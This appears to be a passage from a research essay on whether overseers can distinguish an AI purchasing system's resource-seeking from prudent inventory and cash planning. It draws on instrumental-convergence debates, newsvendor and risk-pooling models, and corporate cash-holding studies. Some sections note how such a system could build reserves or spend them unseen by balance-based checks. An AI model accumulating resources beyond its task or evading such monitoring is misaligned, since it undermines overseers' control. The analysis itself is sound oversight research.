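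A planner with no aim beyond the factory can also face uncertain demand and plan far ahead, and ordinary firms pay for flexibility for both reasons. A general-purpose surplus is therefore evidence of wider aims only to the extent that the overseer's estimate of what the factory needs already accounts for uncertain demand and the planning horizon. If the estimate covers only one quarter and the system was told to plan for three, a general-purpose machine will look like excess even though it is the right purchase.

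### Does usefulness lead to pursuit?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires. But he concluded that we should give no better than even odds that the agent would make choices that help it acquire resources.

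Gallow also warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrifice, then of course it is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, since they show that an agent may make a sacrifice or run a risk to gain power. I think this is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but his theorems don't quantify that sacrifice or risk. An overseer cannot use them to predict whether a system would give up 1% of its protection against stoppages for more cash, or half of it.

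Thorstad objects to predicting a system's behaviour by counting the goals it could have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these values produces someone who prefers robbery, but it does not show that he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most of the shuffled versions favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit a crime. He argues that a system that learns its values from reasonably well-chosen training is in a similar position, so we can learn little about what it will do by counting shuffled reward functions.

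Tarsney concedes much of this and doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems are close to random. His claim is about an observer who doesn't know an agent's basic preferences and considers an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. A company that wrote its purchasing system's objective and tested it for months knows much more than that observer. It may still have misspecified the objective, but it has no reason to treat every possible goal as equally likely.

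The count also depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. In the models of Turner and colleagues, shutdown is often a single state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike, but that would mean the number of states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour. Flexible capacity raises the same problem. A production line that can make one machine in forty colours counts as having forty options, although a planner might value them as little more than one.

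Thorstad's most relevant objection to the criterion is that an agent may pursue something useful but stop well short of getting all it can. He grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad is arguing about whether AI systems would disempower humanity, but his objection also applies to a quarterly budget. Cash is useful to nearly any purchasing system, so its usefulness alone doesn't show whether a system would hold $20,000 more than planned or $2 million more.

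The best formal reply comes from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose result does not depend on counting goals. In their model, an agent exploits a region when the resulting gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region, by its own standards. Thorstad has scruples about robbing the bank, so robbing it would be a large loss by his standards, and the model also predicts that he won't do it. The disagreement is then about how much weight trained systems give to the things their designers care about.

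Thorstad expects language models to do reasonably well. He asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a purchasing agent, because giving people tumours is obviously monstrous, while no single purchase order looks wrong when an agent adds a little to its cash balance every week.

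How much a purchasing system accumulates will depend heavily on what holding assets costs it. If its scoring includes an 8% annual charge on idle money, holding another $1 million has to bring in at least $80,000 a year in benefits that count toward its score. Without that charge, almost any benefit justifies holding the extra million, whether the system is seeking wider influence or only trying to make a stoppage slightly less likely.

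## When does good inventory planning favour flexible stock over specific parts?

A charge for holding assets limits how much a purchasing system accumulates, and much of inventory theory is about weighing that charge against the cost of running out. Under this theory, a company with one product and a slow supplier should keep a buffer of that product's own parts, as the fungibility criterion assumes, but a company with several products should often keep more flexible stock.

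### One product and a slow supplier

The basic tool is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let q be the number of units in stock and F(q) the probability that demand will be q or less. Cu is the cost of being one unit short, usually a lost profit. Co is the cost of having one unit left over, usually its price minus whatever it would fetch afterwards. The best quantity, q*, satisfies

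F(q*) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

The rule comes from asking whether one more unit is worth buying. That unit saves Cu if demand exceeds q and wastes Co otherwise, so the planner adds units until the expected saving equals the expected waste.

The packaging-machine maker planned for 80 gearboxes, and its system held 120. Suppose 80 was the expected demand for the coming quarter, demand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30, and the supplier can't deliver more before the quarter ends. A gearbox costs $1,100 and would fetch $100 as scrap, so Co is $1,000. A missing gearbox loses the company $10,000 of profit on a machine. Then F(q*) is 10,000 ÷ 11,000, or about 0.91, and q* is 120. The system's extra 40 gearboxes therefore bring the stock to the optimal level under the rule. With only the planned 80, the company would have had an even chance of running out.

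For parts that a company reorders all the time, planners usually work out the safety stock separately:

safety stock = z × √(L × σ² + d² × s²)

Here L is the average lead time (the wait between order and delivery) in weeks, s is the standard deviation of the lead time, d is average weekly demand, and σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand. The safety factor z is higher for a more cautious planner. A z of 1.645 gives a 95% chance that stock will last until the next delivery, if demand is roughly normal and independent from week to week.

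Suppose a factory uses an average of 20 custom motors a week, with a standard deviation of 5. If motors always arrive in one week, it needs a safety stock of about 8. If they always take 16 weeks, it needs 33, and if delivery averages 16 weeks with a standard deviation of one week, it needs 47. Cash could not replace those 47 motors in time. If the factory makes only one product, a part that also fits other machines has no advantage either.

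Human managers also build stock against uncertainty. Walton College's *Do Policy Risk and Uncertainty Lead Companies to Stockpile Inventory?* (2020) describes an analysis of 2,451 listed American firms by Jessica Darby and colleagues. Firms exposed to policy risk stockpiled only when it was also unclear what policymakers would do, or when their industry was already volatile. This suggests that they were weighing protection against the cost of carrying stock.

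The newsvendor rule also counts against the criterion. A task-specific part has a high Co because nobody else wants the leftovers. If the company could resell unused gearboxes for $900, Co would fall to $200 and the best stock level would rise from 120 to 142. Other things being equal, a prudent planner therefore keeps a larger surplus of whatever holds its value, and the calculation involves no goals beyond the factory.

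Stockpiling parts is also an expensive defence against a long stoppage, and the ability to switch suppliers can serve the same purpose. In March 2000 a fire at a Philips plant in Albuquerque damaged millions of microchips. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown*, Nokia almost immediately moved its orders to other Philips plants and to Japanese and American suppliers, and its production suffered little. Ericsson, which bought those chips only from the Albuquerque plant, lost $400 million in sales. It would have needed months' worth of chips in stock to get through the disruption.

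### Several products sharing one buffer

Risk pooling means covering several uncertain demands from one reserve. It works because high demand in one place often coincides with low demand in another. Eppen's *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (1979) compared separate stocks at several locations with one central stock, assuming normally distributed demand and the same holding and shortage costs everywhere. The separate stocks had higher expected costs, by an amount that depended on how closely the demands moved together. If the demands were uncorrelated and identically distributed, the cost of central stock rose only with the square root of the number of locations.

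Eppen was writing about places, but the arithmetic is the same for several products that could use one part. Suppose a company makes four machines, each of which needs 1,000 motors a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and motors take a quarter to arrive. With a safety factor of 1.645, each machine needs a buffer of 164.5 motors of its own, which comes to 658 in all. If one motor fits all four machines, the buffer depends on the variability of total demand:

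shared buffer = z × σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of products, σ is now the standard deviation of each product's demand over the lead time, and ρ is the correlation between any two demands. The results for four machines are:

| Correlation between demands | Separate buffers | Shared buffer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 658 | 329 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 658 | 435 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 658 | 520 | 21% |
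| 0.75 | 658 | 593 | 10% |
| 1 | 658 | 658 | None |

At a correlation of 1, all four demands rise together, so no machine has spare motors when another runs short. A general recession could push the correlation towards 1 even if a company's products normally sell to different customers.

*Safety stocks and component commonality* points to the need for service measures that cover several products at once. Four separate buffers, each set at 95%, give only an 81% chance that no machine runs short, whereas the shared buffer of 329 motors gives 95%. If 81% were good enough, about 180 shared motors would do. To judge how large a shared buffer should be, an overseer therefore has to establish what level of service the company wants, and for which products.

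Pooling doesn't always reduce total stock. Under the newsvendor rule, planners stock less than average demand when a leftover costs more than a lost sale. If Cu ÷ (Cu + Co) were 0.3, the company would stock about 3,790 separate motors but 3,895 shared ones. A system that switched to common parts for good reasons could therefore hold more stock than before, all of it more general.

### What a common part costs

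Component commonality means designing several products around the same part. In *The Effect of Commonality on Safety Stock in a Simple Inventory Model*, Baker, Magazine and Nuttle (1986) looked for the smallest total safety stock that met a service target for two products. Later work treats commonality's reduction of safety stock as well established, but *Component commonality under no-holdback allocation rules* (2014) proves that average cost may not fall even though stock and unfilled orders do.

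Price is a large part of the difficulty. A motor that fits four machines usually costs more than one that fits a single machine, and the company pays the premium on every motor it uses, including those that never sit in the buffer. If a specific motor costs $100, a common one costs $105, and holding stock costs 5% of its value per quarter, the smaller buffer saves about $1,600 a quarter, but the premium on 4,000 motors adds $20,000. The common motor would break even only if its premium were about 41 cents.

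If the company instead sells these machines for one season and then scraps the leftovers, avoiding 329 unwanted motors saves nearly their whole purchase price, so it could afford a premium of about $7.60. *Component commonality in a multiple-period inventory model with service level constraints* (1999) similarly found that a more expensive common part was often worthwhile in a single-period model but almost never in a multiple-period one.

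A planner can avoid most of the premium by using specific motors first and common ones only when those run out. If the company stocks each specific motor at its average demand, it will use about 160 common motors a quarter and pay a premium of $800. It needs a reserve of roughly 375 common motors, because spare specific motors for one machine still can't go into another, but the smaller reserve saves about $1,300 a quarter in holding costs. *Using commonality as backup safety stock* (2002) found that this mixed strategy beat both all-specific and all-common stock, and could be worthwhile even when the common part cost significantly more.

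Under the mixed strategy, the planner keeps costs down by stocking specific parts to meet expected demand and general-purpose parts as the reserve. An overseer who scores only the stock beyond expected demand will therefore find that all of it is general-purpose.

Sharing one part can also create a surplus of specific ones. *Commonality Strategies* (Van Mieghem, 2004) models two products, each of which needs one part that could be shared and another that could not. Suppose a company holds 50 control boards that fit only machine A, 50 that fit only machine B, and 30 that fit either, and each machine needs its own type of housing. The company can build up to 80 of either machine, so the best plan includes 80 housings for A and 80 for B. But it has only 130 boards, so at least 30 housings will be left over whatever customers order. The company needs these extra housings so that it can use the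 flexible boards in either machine.

Postponement achieves something similar without a new part. A pump maker could keep unpainted housings and paint each one after a customer has picked a colour. It can then pool demand across colours, as long as painting takes less time than customers will wait. Unpainted housings have more uses than painted ones inside the factory, but a scrap dealer would probably pay the same for both, so the unpainted ones would be no more useful to an AI system trying to rent servers.

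### Why flexibility can pay when demands rise together

Van Mieghem (1998), in *Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources*, showed that when a company has to choose its capacity before seeing demand, it can be worth paying extra for capacity that makes either of two products, even if their demands are perfectly correlated. This is because the products can differ in margins and costs. When demand for both is high, the company can give the flexible capacity to the product that earns more. The table of shared buffers suggests that flexibility is pointless at a correlation of 1, which is wrong for such a company.

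Van Mieghem's later model gives an exact condition for shared parts. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two specific boards, c₄ and c₅ the costs of the two housings, and v₁ and v₂ the values of selling each machine before deducting parts. Machine 1 is the more valuable. With independent demands, the company should stock some shared boards if each costs less than

c₁ + c₂ − (c₁ + c₄)(c₂ + c₅) ÷ v₁

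If every part costs $100, machine 1 is worth $1,000 and machine 2 is worth $400, the limit is $160. With perfectly correlated demands, the last term becomes v₂(c₁ + c₄) ÷ v₁, and the limit falls to $120. The company should still pay up to 20% more for a board that fits both machines. If both machines were worth $1,000, the limit would be zero at perfect correlation, because moving a board from one machine to the other would gain nothing.

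These premiums are much higher than 41 cents on a $100 motor. Van Mieghem's basic model covers one period, gives leftover stock no value, and lets the company buy a few shared boards alongside the specific ones. His formula therefore determines whether the company should buy any shared boards, and buying a few is much easier to justify than replacing every specific board.

*Optimal Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources, Considering Pricing and Correlated Demands* studies a firm that sets its prices after it sees demand. Flexible capacity could be worthwhile for that firm even when demands moved perfectly together, and might not be when they moved in opposite directions. An overseer therefore needs to know margins and prices, as well as the correlation between demands, to judge whether flexible capacity is excessive.

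### A little flexibility gains most of the benefit

*Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, working paper 1991, journal article 1995) examines how much flexible capacity a company with many products should have, using car assembly at General Motors. Its first example has two plants, each able to build 100 cars a year, and two products, each equally likely to have demand for 50, 100 or 150 cars. If each plant builds only one product, expected sales are 167 cars. If both plants can build both products, expected sales are 178. The company could reach about the same figure by adding 15 cars of capacity to each single-product plant. A planner might therefore choose flexible or dedicated capacity because it was cheaper that year, so the choice would be weak evidence of motive.

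Jordan and Graves's main example had ten plants and ten products. Each plant could build 100 units. Demand for each product was independent of the others, with an expected value of 100, a standard deviation of 40, and limits of 20 and 180. They drew random demands many times, assigned production to the plants to sell as much as possible, and averaged the results for different arrangements of links, where a link means that a particular plant can build a particular product.

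| Arrangement | Links | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one product | 10 | 853 |
| Two products per plant, in five separate groups | 20 | 896 |
| One chain with a link missing | 19 | 929 |
| One complete chain | 20 | 950 |
| Every plant builds every product | 100 | 954 |

In a complete chain, each plant builds two products and shares one with each neighbour, with the last plant linked to the first. If demand for one product rises, its plant can shift some of its other work to the next plant, which does the same in turn. Spare capacity at a distant plant can therefore help meet demand for a product that plant cannot build. The chain gains 96% of the benefit of full flexibility. The five separate groups have just as many links but gain less than half of that benefit, because spare capacity cannot leave its group.

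Jordan and Graves then used adjusted data on sixteen real car models, where demands for similar cars were positively correlated. Full flexibility would have required 110 new links and raised expected sales from 1.76 million to 1.92 million. Six well-placed links would have achieved 94% of that gain. A different plan did almost as well, so an overseer can't simply check a system's choice against a single correct arrangement.

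The finding holds up well in later work, with some limits. *Tactical Fixed Job Scheduling with Spread-Time Constraints* (2014) tested it on machines that process different classes of job and found that limited flexibility was almost as good as total flexibility. *Optimality of Random Regular Graphs in Sparse Network Designs* (2026) notes that the long chain is sometimes not the best arrangement, even among networks with the same average number of links. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this literature usually treats uncertainty as independent of the design. If adding a product to a plant makes that plant less reliable, for example, more flexibility may not increase sales.

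### A prudent planner's appetite levels off

In the ten-plant example, the first ten added links complete the chain and raise expected sales by 97 units, while the remaining eighty raise them by 4. Suppose each sale earns $1,000 and each link costs $5,000 over the same period. The first ten links would cost $50,000 and bring in $97,000, but the other eighty would cost $400,000 and bring in $4,000. We can therefore predict that a prudent planner who wants to sell more of these ten products will buy only the first ten links.

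Shared stock also has diminishing returns. With four uncorrelated demands, the company has a 5% chance of needing one more motor beyond a buffer of 329, a 1% chance beyond 465 and a 0.1% chance beyond 618. Each extra motor costs as much to hold as the last, so at some point another one isn't worth buying. Pooling across more products also brings smaller and smaller gains. The buffer per product falls from 165 motors for one product to 82 for four and 41 for sixteen. At a correlation of 0.5, it never falls below 116, however many products share the stock.

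The prediction doesn't cover the first few purchases. In the incomplete chain, the missing link is worth 21 units of sales, more than twice the average for all ten links. *Effect of increasing component commonality on service level and holding cost* (1992) likewise found increasing returns as two products shared more components, up to three. A system may therefore buy flexibility faster as it nears a complete arrangement, and an overseer who sees only those purchases might mistake this for a growing drive to acquire resources.

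The prediction also assumes that the planner bears the costs of its purchases. If a system's score ignores spending, its purchases may never level off, even if it has no aim beyond the factory.

The prudent kind of flexibility is also fairly narrow. Jordan and Graves point out that a plant doesn't need to build both cars and trucks if one plant builds trucks and vans and another builds vans and cars, because this chain connects all three products. Risk pooling gives a planner a reason to want assets that serve several of the company's products, but no reason to want assets that would be useful outside the company, such as computing power that no production or planning task needs.

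### When would the criterion flag a sound plan?

For a common part that replaces specific ones completely, the main conditions fit into one approximate formula. The highest premium worth paying, as a share of the specific part's price, is

premium = h × z × (σ ÷ μ) × √L × (1 − √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n))

Here h is the cost of holding stock for a quarter as a share of its value, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of one product's quarterly demand, and L is the lead time in quarters. For the four machines it gives 0.41%, which matches the 41 cents. Changing one condition at a time gives:

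| Case | Highest premium worth paying |
|---|---|
| Four products, no correlation, lead time of one quarter | 0.41% |
| One product | 0 |
| Sixteen products | 0.62% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.17% |
| Lead time of four quarters | 0.82% |
| Standard deviation at 40% of average demand | 1.6% |

Long lead times strengthen the case for flexible stock when several products could share a part, because the delay makes each product's separate buffer larger and there is more to gain by combining them. If there is only one product, a long lead time is a reason to hold that product's own parts.

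All of these premiums are small. A company that reorders its parts indefinitely will seldom benefit from replacing every cheap specific part with a more expensive common one, and a system that does so is worth questioning. A sound plan is more likely to produce a general-purpose surplus where the company pays the premium only on its reserve, where products go out of date quickly, or where a few links are added between existing plants.

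In those cases, subtracting need line by line can again produce a false surplus. Suppose the controller's model treats the four machines separately and lists a need for 658 spare motors, each specific to one machine. The system instead holds only 375 common motors as backup. Subtraction then gives a shortfall of 658 specific motors and an excess of 375 motors, all general-purpose. The criterion would flag this stockpile, although the system has cut the company's reserve by 43% and holds every motor to keep the four machines in production.

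## What do company cash reserves teach about telling prudence from self-interest?

A company can spend cash on almost anything, while a motor that fits four machines is only useful for making machines. Economists have studied a human version of the overseer's problem for decades. A large cash balance may protect a company from bad luck or serve the managers who control it, and the accounts look the same either way.

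In 1995 the investor Kirk Kerkorian pressed the carmaker Chrysler to pay out part of its nearly $8 billion in cash, and tried to take control of the company. In February 1996 he agreed to stop his takeover attempts for five years, and Chrysler agreed to return any cash above $7.5 billion to its shareholders, but the deal didn't settle what the remaining cash was for. Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1999) use the case in *The determinants and implications of corporate cash holdings* to ask whether there is a right amount of cash for a company to hold.

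### Why a company might hold more cash than it needs today

Under the precautionary explanation, a company adds to its cash until the cost of holding another dollar equals the benefit. Holding cash is costly because it earns a low return and the state taxes the interest twice, first as company income and then as shareholders' income. Cash lets the company keep investing when outside funding is unavailable or too expensive. Outside funding can be expensive partly because investors know less about the company than its managers do, so they pay less for its shares and bonds.

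This account predicts that companies with risky cash flows, good investment opportunities or poor access to capital markets will hold more cash, and Opler and colleagues found that pattern among listed American companies from 1971 to 1994. The account also predicts more cash at companies whose assets are mostly firm-specific, because those assets are hard to sell quickly for cash. A purchasing system with a warehouse full of custom gearboxes therefore has a reason to hold more cash.

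The rival account comes from agency theory, which studies companies run by people who do not own them. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects would spend it badly rather than return it to shareholders. Opler and colleagues add that managers like cash more than shareholders do, because it lowers the company's risk and gives managers more discretion. Managers may therefore give the precautionary motive too much weight. In that case, a self-interested manager defends the cash balance with the same arguments as a prudent one, and may sincerely believe them.

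The balance may also have built up without anyone choosing it. Cash piles up when profits exceed spending and no debt is due, and it shrinks when profits fall short. Opler and colleagues found some support for this too, since companies that did well tended to accumulate more cash than the precautionary model predicted. An AI purchasing system that came in under budget every month, with no instruction to return the difference, would build a surplus the same way.

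### Cash in place of inventory

In the 1970s, inventory made up about 25% of the assets of listed American companies and cash about 5%. By 2017, inventory had fallen to about 10% and cash had risen to between 20% and 25%. The finance professor Shawn Thomas gave these figures in SupplyChainBrain's *Is Cash Replacing Inventory As a Hedge Against Supply-Chain Risk?* (2017) and pointed out that the total had stayed near 30%. This suggests that companies replaced one buffer with the other, but the two trends could also be a coincidence.

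In *Cash Reserves as a Hedge against Supply-Chain Risk*, Kulchania and Thomas (2017) studied inventory cuts that had an outside cause. Trucking deregulation in the United States made transport much cheaper, and companies cut their inventories. Because their cash policies did not prompt the cuts, any later change in their cash holdings is more likely to be a result of the cuts. With less stock on hand, a late shipment did more damage. Kulchania and Thomas found that these higher disruption costs help explain why average cash holdings rose. Companies that expected disruptions to be expensive generally saved more of the money that leaner inventories had freed.

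They also found that cash holdings fell significantly after disruptions, which suggests that companies used their reserves to pay for emergencies. In the SupplyChainBrain article, Thomas gives the example of a slowdown by dockworkers on the American West Coast in 2014 and 2015. Seasonal clothes were stuck on ships, so apparel companies used their cash to have the clothes made again and flown in. He thought this probably still cost less than filling warehouses in advance, and that a bank would have been slow to lend the money.

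Thomas put supply risk only "somewhere in the top three factors" behind the rise in cash. Some companies kept cash abroad because bringing it home would have meant a large tax bill. Apple held more than $250 billion in 2017 and had pushed much of its inventory onto its suppliers.

### Parts in place of cash

Sanz's study of American manufacturers, cited earlier, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Sanz starts with a model of a company that needs two inputs, a generic one it can always buy and a specialised one it can buy only when that input's supply network is working. When the network fails, the company has to use whatever it stored in the previous period. The company can also carry cash forward, and borrowing is costly and limited.

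If the specialised input is never disrupted, the company's best plan is to store no parts and hold some cash, which is cheaper to keep and can pay for either input. As disruption becomes more likely, the company should store more of the specialised input and hold less cash, but it should always keep some to pay for the generic input. It may also borrow to build the stock.

To test this, Sanz used customs records for 895 listed manufacturers from 2007 to 2021. He counted the alternative suppliers for each input a company imported, then averaged the counts, weighted by import volume. Fewer alternatives mean higher supplier scarcity. An increase of one standard deviation in scarcity was associated with 6.6% more input inventory, 13.3% less cash and 3.4% more debt, all measured as shares of assets and relative to their averages.

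In a company with $1 billion of assets and average ratios, that would mean about $5 million more in inputs, $21 million less in cash and $8 million more in debt. Cash would drop from about 70% to 65% of cash and inputs combined. Cash falls by several times as much as inputs rise, which Sanz did not expect from the model. He suggests that differences between companies may not match how one company adjusts over time, and that accounts record cash more accurately than inventory.

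Companies with scarce suppliers may differ from others in many ways, so Sanz also looked for a source of scarcity unrelated to their current finances. He compiled 1,480 terms for new technologies and materials, such as "semiconductor" and "laser", from a trade magazine's articles of 1986 to 1995, and counted how often companies used them in their annual reports of those years. Companies that adopted such technologies early still depended on specialised inputs decades later, but the direct effects of adoption on investment and research spending had faded by 2006. He estimated effects two to three times as large when he used only the scarcity predicted by this history, for the 486 companies with old enough records. He had to assume that the old technology choices affect today's cash only through supplier scarcity, which nobody can test directly.

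Companies with scarce suppliers may instead change their finances to defend against being squeezed on price, like the newspaper publisher who depends on someone else's press. Floods help separate the two explanations, because a flood at a supplier's site reminds managers that supply can fail but does not make the part more specialised. The average flood lasted 11 days. Over the following five years, affected companies' input inventories rose by 7.1% and their debt by 4.2% relative to similar companies. Their cash fell by 2.5%, but this was only marginally significant, so the floods support the claim about parts better than the claim about cash.

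Sanz's paper dates from January 2024 and also appears in Ohio State's working paper series. It doesn't seem to have been published in a journal since, so his estimates may still change.

### What cash can and cannot hedge

Kulchania and Thomas's findings fit with Sanz's if we consider what a company can still buy after a shock. The clothes stuck at sea were replaceable because factories could make more and send them by air. But if the only plant that makes a certain chip burns down, no amount of money will buy that chip next week. Cash hedges a shortage to the extent that someone can still supply the missing item soon enough and at an acceptable price, and a company needs a stock of the item itself to hedge the rest.

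The packaging-machine maker's gearboxes show how the choice depends on both risks. As before, an unused gearbox loses $1,000 when the company scraps it, and a missing one loses $10,000 of profit. Suppose a replacement bought in an emergency costs $1,400 more than usual, and that holding cash costs nothing. If p is the chance that the supplier fails and the company ends up one gearbox short, and a is the chance that it can then find a replacement, the expected gains are

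spare gearbox: 10,000p − 1,000(1 − p)

cash: 8,600 × p × a

| Chance of being one gearbox short | Cash is the better reserve if the chance of finding a replacement is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 40% | 99% |

Above about 42%, the spare gearbox is better even if a replacement is certain. The comparison slightly undervalues cash, which could pay for a missing controller instead. Thomas made a similar point to Supply Chain Dive, saying that stocks of particular items cannot cover all the causes of disruption and quickly go out of date.

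So the kind of surplus that the fungibility criterion should treat as suspicious depends on the market. If a system buys parts from one fragile supplier, it is prudent to hold more parts and less cash, as the criterion assumes, so a large cash surplus is hard to explain as protection against a shortage. If the parts are always on sale, the prudent company in Sanz's model holds cash and no parts, so a stockpile of parts needs explaining. Before applying the criterion, an overseer should ask what the cash would buy after a shock, and from whom.

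Having plenty of cash may not help a company switch suppliers either. Sanz examined the American tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, which typically added 25% to the cost of an affected product. Up to a year later, affected companies had not moved their purchases of those products to other countries, and companies with above-average cash had moved no more than the rest. The test is indirect because a tariff leaves the Chinese supplier open, so companies may simply have paid the tariff.

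Unlike spare parts, cash can pay a company's bills while production is stopped. *Efficiency or resiliency?* (Acharya, Almeida and colleagues, 2022) models a company that has to repay a debt before it delivers an order and cannot borrow more. Every dollar it spends on spare stock, backup capacity or extra suppliers makes a late delivery less likely but a missed debt payment more likely. In the paper's data, companies at greater risk of financial default spent less on protecting their operations. The effect was about twice as strong for long-term debt falling due within two years as for long-term debt in general.

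A company's cash surplus may be prudent even if its warehouse is short of parts, because the surplus protects the company's solvency. But whether a purchasing system's task includes protecting solvency depends on what its operators told it to do. If they asked it only to keep the assembly line supplied, building a reserve for the company's debts is beyond its task, even if the finance department might find the reserve useful.

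### How researchers estimate excess cash

To say that a company holds too much cash, researchers need an estimate of the right amount. The usual method takes a large sample of companies and fits a regression that predicts cash from characteristics that should matter, such as size, growth prospects and the riskiness of cash flow. The prediction counts as normal, and

excess cash = actual cash − predicted cash

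For example, if the regression predicts that a company with $500 million of sales will hold cash equal to 12% of sales, but it holds 20%, its excess is 8% of sales, or $40 million.

Researchers usually measure a company's growth prospects by its market value relative to its book value, but the cash it holds also affects its market value. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2005), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, therefore predicted the market-to-book ratio from other variables before using it to estimate normal cash. Otherwise, part of the excess cash would have been counted as normal because of its effect on market value.

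This method measures how unusual a company's cash holdings are, which doesn't show whether they are prudent. If all managers hoarded cash, the prediction would include the average amount of hoarding, and only the worst cases would show an excess. The excess also includes the effect of any factor the researcher left out. *Multinationals and the High Cash Holdings Puzzle*, by Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson, uses a different baseline: what a company with the same characteristics would have held in the late 1990s. Measured that way, American companies' abnormal cash averaged 1.86% of assets after the financial crisis. But only multinationals' abnormal cash had grown during the 2000s, and they ended up holding over 3% more of their assets in cash than comparable domestic companies. Something about operating abroad had changed their holdings, and a regression that ignored it would have made them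 all look like hoarders. Foreign taxes are one possible explanation, which *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* compares with precautionary saving.

### Which evidence moved the debate?

Prudence and self-interest both predict large cash holdings, so researchers could not tell which explanation was right from the composition of a company's reserves alone. They made progress by also examining who was monitoring the managers, how much investors thought the cash was worth, and where it went.

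Opler and colleagues found that companies with excess cash spent only slightly more than others on new projects and takeovers, though they should have spent the excess if Jensen was right. Most large falls in excess cash came from operating losses, as one would expect of a reserve. Opler and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence that the cash "burns a hole in management's pockets". At about the same time, however, Jarrad Harford found that cash-rich companies were more likely to make acquisitions, and that these were more likely to reduce shareholders' wealth.

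The growth of cash reserves over time also favoured prudence as the explanation. In *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) found that the average ratio of cash to assets more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. Cash flows had become riskier, and companies held less inventory and did more research. The rise was much larger in industries where risk had grown, and they could not explain it by conflicts between managers and shareholders.

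The strongest evidence for the agency account came from comparing companies by how easily shareholders could discipline their managers. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith used four measures of governance. Two counted defences against takeover, which protect managers from being replaced, and the others measured how much of the company large institutional investors and public pension funds owned. For each measure they kept the top and bottom thirds of companies and discarded the middle. Using data from 1990 to 2003, they then estimated, in simplified form,

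market value = b × excess cash + c × excess cash × good governance + other factors

where good governance is 1 for the top third and 0 for the bottom third. A dollar of excess cash is worth b to investors in a badly governed company and b + c in a well-governed one.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007) estimate that investors value a dollar of cash in a poorly governed company at $0.42 to $0.88, and report that good governance roughly doubles this value. They attribute the discount to poorly governed companies running down their excess cash faster and putting it into low-return assets, an effect that good governance cancelled out. Schauten (2008) reports a similar gap for large European companies outside Britain, with a euro of excess cash worth €0.89 under poor governance and €1.45 under good governance.

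These figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Doubling $0.88 gives $1.76, and a company whose cash was worth that much per dollar could sell a dollar of shares, bank the money and make its owners 76 cents richer. Raising money would have to be extremely expensive to prevent this.

The size of a company's cash balance is a poor guide to how well the company is governed. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith cite earlier evidence that companies hold more cash in countries that protect investors badly. But Harford, Mansi and Maxwell, in *Corporate Governance and Firm Cash Holdings*, found that weakly governed American companies held less cash than others because they spent it sooner, mainly on acquisitions. Suppose two managers each receive $10 million of spare cash a year. One who spends it after six months will hold about $5 million at any time, and one who keeps it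 for three years will hold $30 million. Someone who looked only at the balances would suspect the second manager, although the weakly governed companies in the study behaved more like the first.

An AI system that spent its cash on cloud contracts as soon as the money arrived would likewise have no cash surplus. Its overseer would have to look at payments as well as balances.

Spending reserves in a crisis does not prove that a manager held them out of prudence either. Tut (2021), in *External Financing, Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, found that weakly governed companies were the most willing to invest their previously saved cash during the 2008 financial crisis. Afterwards, they put a larger share of their excess cash into rebuilding their balances. Both behaviors would look prudent at a well-governed company.

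The accounts are also compatible, since risk can explain why the average company holds more cash than it used to, while weak oversight explains why some companies waste what they hold. *Managing Liquidity in Production Networks* finds, for instance, that companies in industries at the centre of the supply network hold more cash than others, and that differences in governance do not explain this. Those companies are more exposed to shocks from the rest of the economy.

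### What carries over to AI systems

The rule about what cash can hedge applies whoever holds the cash, because it depends on suppliers and prices, not the buyer's psychology. An overseer can also copy the regression method by comparing a system's reserves with those of similar factories under human planners. Comparing them with the reserves of other copies of the same AI would be much less useful, because any flaw shared by every copy would be included in the estimate of normal cash.

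For the companies Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith studied, share prices reflected what investors expected managers to do with the cash, but a purchasing system's account has no equivalent measure. On the other hand, an overseer can change how closely a company supervises its system from one month to the next, whereas corporate governance changes so slowly that researchers mostly have to compare different companies.

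The most important difference between company managers and AI systems is that economists knew roughly what a self-interested manager would want. Managers like secure jobs, discretion and larger companies to run, so researchers knew to examine takeover defences, acquisitions and investments with low returns. An AI system's aims, if it has any beyond its task, may not be ones that overseers have anticipated. How it uses its reserve may still be informative, but the overseer would have to recognise a suspicious purchase without knowing what the system was trying to achieve.

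Investors would eventually notice if a manager bought a failing competitor, but a system scored on its closing cash balance could accumulate cash for years without making a single questionable payment.

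## When would an acquisitive or faulty AI pile up specific parts?

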